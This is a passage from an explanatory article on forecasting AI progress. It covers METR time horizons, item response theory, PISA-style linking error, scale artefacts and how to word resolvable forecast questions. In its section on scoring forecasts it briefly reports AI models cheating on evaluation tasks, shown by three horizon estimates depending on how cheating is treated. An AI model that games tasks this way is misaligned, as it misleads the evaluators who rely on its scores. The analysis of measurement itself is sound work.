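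Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve, f, converts the time a task takes a human into a difficulty. In their fuller model, a task can also be easier or harder than its length suggests, and related tasks can share this difference. The time horizon is then the task length at which an AI model has an even chance of succeeding at a task of typical difficulty for that length.

They tested whether this was an improvement by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results on each group from the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons lay outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

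Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on this suite than of the length of task a model can do.

A forecaster can extrapolate ability first and then convert the result to hours. The conversion is the weak point, because METR's tasks go up to only about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty might level off again, and horizons would rise quickly with little gain in ability, or it might rise more steeply. Any date for a 167-hour task therefore depends on how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours, which nobody has measured.

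Error bars can also be too narrow if they treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent. In the analysis, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at six tasks.

### Adding linking error to a forecast

A link is an estimate, so the forecast has to include its uncertainty. School testers call this *linking error*. According to *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024), it describes how much a trend could vary with the choice of questions. If s₁ and s₂ are the ordinary errors of the two scores and L is the linking error, and all three are independent, the error of the change is

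√(s₁² + s₂² + L²)

The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) puts the linking error for reading between 2015 and 2018 at 3.93 points. Suppose a country's score falls by 8 points and each year's score has a sampling error of 2.5 points. Without the linking error, the error of the change is 3.5 points, so the fall is more than twice its error and is statistically significant. Including the linking error raises the error of the change to 5.3 points, so the fall is no longer significant and could be chance.

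Testing more pupils would shrink the 2.5 but not the 3.93. Similarly, running a new AI model a hundred times on each task makes its score more precise without improving the link to last year's suite. A forecaster need not add linking error when every model took the same version of the test.

For METR's suites, the seven overlap models give a rough estimate of the conversion error. Their horizons typically differ from the fitted line by 0.37 doublings, or a factor of about 1.3. The converted horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 230 minutes, with a 95% interval of about 110 to 480 minutes that accounts for both this scatter and the uncertainty of the line itself.

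The slope of the link is also uncertain, and this matters more for long forecasts. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.08 to 1.45, so the old doubling time of 165 days converts to between 114 and 154 days on the new suite. Over five doublings, that range spreads the forecast date by more than six months, even without any uncertainty about the models' progress.

The other sources of error are larger. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time on the new suite since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could be from 170 to 729 minutes. The shortest doubling time and longest horizon give about 400 days to reach a 167-hour horizon, while the longest doubling time and shortest horizon give about 950. Both estimates are unlikely to be at these extremes at once, so this range is wider than a 95% interval.

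A simulation is a better way to combine the ranges. The forecaster draws a starting point, a growth rate and a link at random from their ranges, works out the date, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 80% of the dates forms an 80% interval. If the same faulty data affect both the starting point and the growth rate, the forecaster should draw the two jointly so that their errors are correlated. The simulation should also include more than one shape of curve, such as the four in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

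METR's intervals already allow for a different choice of tasks, so a forecaster who adds the full linking error to them counts the same error twice and will be somewhat too cautious. The opposite mistake is probably more common. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the measure's main creators writes that many people overstate the precision of the estimates.

### When the old models are gone

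Overlap models are easy to collect while companies still offer them. METR tested o1-preview and the first GPT-4 on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. A few options remain after a model is withdrawn.

NAEP could not give its 1986 booklets to the 9-year-olds it tested in 1984 because they had grown older, so it gave the 1984 booklets to new pupils. An AI tester can likewise run the new model on the old test if someone has kept the tasks, harness and scorer. This gives f1(B), the new model's score on the old test, which is enough to measure progress on the old scale. The method works until new models approach a perfect score on the old test, so it is best to do it early.

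If no model has taken both the first and latest versions, intermediate versions can connect them. One set of models links version 1 to version 2, and another links version 2 to version 3. Each link adds error. If three links have independent errors of 0.4 doublings each, the total error is 0.4 × √3, or about 0.7 doublings.

Models with downloadable weights can serve as permanent overlap models, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a tester has saved. They tend to be less capable than the leading models, though, so they show how a new version of a test changes the scores of weaker models but leave its effect on the strongest ones uncertain.

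In 2015, PISA moved from paper to computers and stopped counting unreached questions at the end of a test as wrong. The OECD added the uncertainty from the change to its tests of whether trends were significant, rather than recalculating earlier results under the new method. AI researchers could account for similar uncertainty in the time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which METR copied from the old suite into its longest trend. They could estimate a plausible range for how much the new suite would have changed those horizons, and use it to test whether the doubling time of 196 days is as stable as it looks.

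If two versions of a measure have no models or test items in common, and the model outputs have been lost, the only sound choice is to plot the versions as separate lines, which still show progress within each version.

### When the scale has no natural units

Even a perfectly linked series can show a false acceleration. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every year, and the IRT formula with a slope of 1 describes its scores on a fixed test.

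| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Gain in points | – | 3 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 |

The scale alone makes progress seem to take off in the fourth year and stall in the seventh. The IRT abilities would show a straight line, though this conclusion depends on the assumption that every test follows the same S-shaped curve.

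Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units that are equal in the way that degrees are. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but how much better depends on assumptions built into the scale. This also applies to time horizons, even though they are measured in hours. After METR's correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If hours measured ability directly, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI, which few people would accept. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours.

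The change of units matters most where a measure joins easy tests to hard ones. Epoch AI gives an example of two benchmarks with equal difficulty but different slopes. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. IRT is supposed to correct for this by estimating each slope. If those estimates are wrong, or the tests do not share one curve, some of the difference will show up as a change in the speed of progress.

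Lewis thinks this could explain part of the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning appeared that year, at about the same time as reasoning models, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. Similarly, about a quarter of METR's suite consists of very short software tasks from one source, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another. The trend in raw scores bends upwards at about 25%, as models move from the short tasks to the longer ones.

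If Lewis is right, the two measures share a source of error, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if the new benchmarks separate models better and the formula accounts for this correctly. Most scores come from recent models, which score near the maximum on older benchmarks, so the slopes of those benchmarks are hard to estimate. Lewis did not refit the index on old and new benchmarks separately, which would be a natural check.

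Ho and colleagues' method detected a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. But when they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A forecaster might reasonably give some weight to faster growth since 2024, but not treat its size as known.

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by asking about outcomes that matter whatever the scale. For example, they can ask when a model will succeed at half of a given set of 40-hour tasks, which has a definite answer even if hours are a poor measure of ability. If they instead ask whether progress in 2027 will be twice as fast as in 2026, the answer may be different on every chart.

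### Writing a question that survives a revision

In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6's result had convinced her that her forecast was much too low, and she guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She doubted that METR would find enough suitable tasks, and wondered whether the idea of a time horizon still made sense for projects that teams normally divide into smaller pieces.

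To see how much the scoring rule can matter, suppose the January forecast had been resolved using GPT-5.6 Sol, which has three horizons, one for each way of treating cheating. A common way to score a forecast like Cotra's is to penalise each percentile separately. If the outcome is above the value given for percentile q, the penalty is q times the distance between them, and if it is below, the penalty is (1 − q) times the distance. If distance is measured in doublings, 12 hours and 48 hours are equally far from 24 hours.

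| Treatment of cheating | Outcome | Total penalty for the three percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 1.2 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 1.9 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Over 4.8 |

An outcome of exactly 24 hours would have received a penalty of 0.3. The forecast is too high under METR's standard rule and too low under the other two. The penalty at one extreme is four times as large as at the other. It is also unclear which suite should count, because METR moved to the TH2 suite in November.

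Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, shows the same difficulty with a simpler score. The best model in the original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, 2026).

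A question on whether any model will pass 70% on "Humanity's Last Exam" by the end of 2026 would resolve yes from the first of these results and no from the second. The 6-point gap cannot be used to convert scores between the two versions, because the model, the questions and the tester all differ. A conversion would require testing at least one model, and preferably several, on both versions with the same tools.

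Results can also change after a question has closed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. The post first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

A question about METR's horizons might read as follows:

> What is the longest 50% time horizon METR will have published by 31 December 2027 for a publicly available model on the TH2 suite, as the suite stood in November 2026? The answer is METR's central estimate, using its standard harness and number of runs and its rule that cheating counts as failure. Corrections published by 31 March 2028 count. If METR replaces the suite, the last result on TH2 is used. If METR gives only a lower limit for the longest horizon, the forecast is scored on whether more than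 half its probability was on values above that limit.

The three-month grace period is a compromise. Using the first published number settles the question quickly but leaves obvious mistakes uncorrected, while accepting every later correction keeps the question open indefinitely.

If a forecast specifies one version of the suite, that version may become too easy and the answer may no longer interest anyone. The alternative is to forecast whatever METR's main chart shows at the time, but then the forecaster also has to predict any revision to the suite. If there is a 70% chance that the suite stays the same, and the chance of passing some threshold is 60% without a revision and 40% with one, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. Publishing these three probabilities along with the total lets readers check later whether the forecaster was wrong about the models or about the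 measurement.

Questions about the ECI need slightly different terms. In a reply to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said that it would try to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as it added benchmarks. A question can specify those two anchor scores so that any later change of anchors is easy to undo. It should also give the download date, because new data can move the other scores even if the anchors stay fixed.

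### What the 2026 scorecard can tell us

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were higher than most other people's.

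Todd gives two main reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old and new ones. Todd had also treated every benchmark point as equal, and later realised that going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. In the IRT formula, those two steps are nearly the same size, at 0.7 and 0.8 units, while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. This doubling rule works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double.

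The measurement can matter when forecasts are closer together. Most people expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd expected 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and considers that on track. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though anything from no change to 50% longer is hard to rule out. An outcome of 4.5 hours would be outside Todd's range, but a 20% correction would raise it to 5.4 hours, which is within the range.

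A correction of that size could not make the FrontierMath forecasts accurate, and some of the other evidence doesn't involve a benchmark. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is a poor measure of ability because prices and marketing also affect it, but a new scorer or set of tasks can't have caused the increase.

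Forecasts have not always been too low. In Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while the median for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, though the result could still fall within the stated interval.
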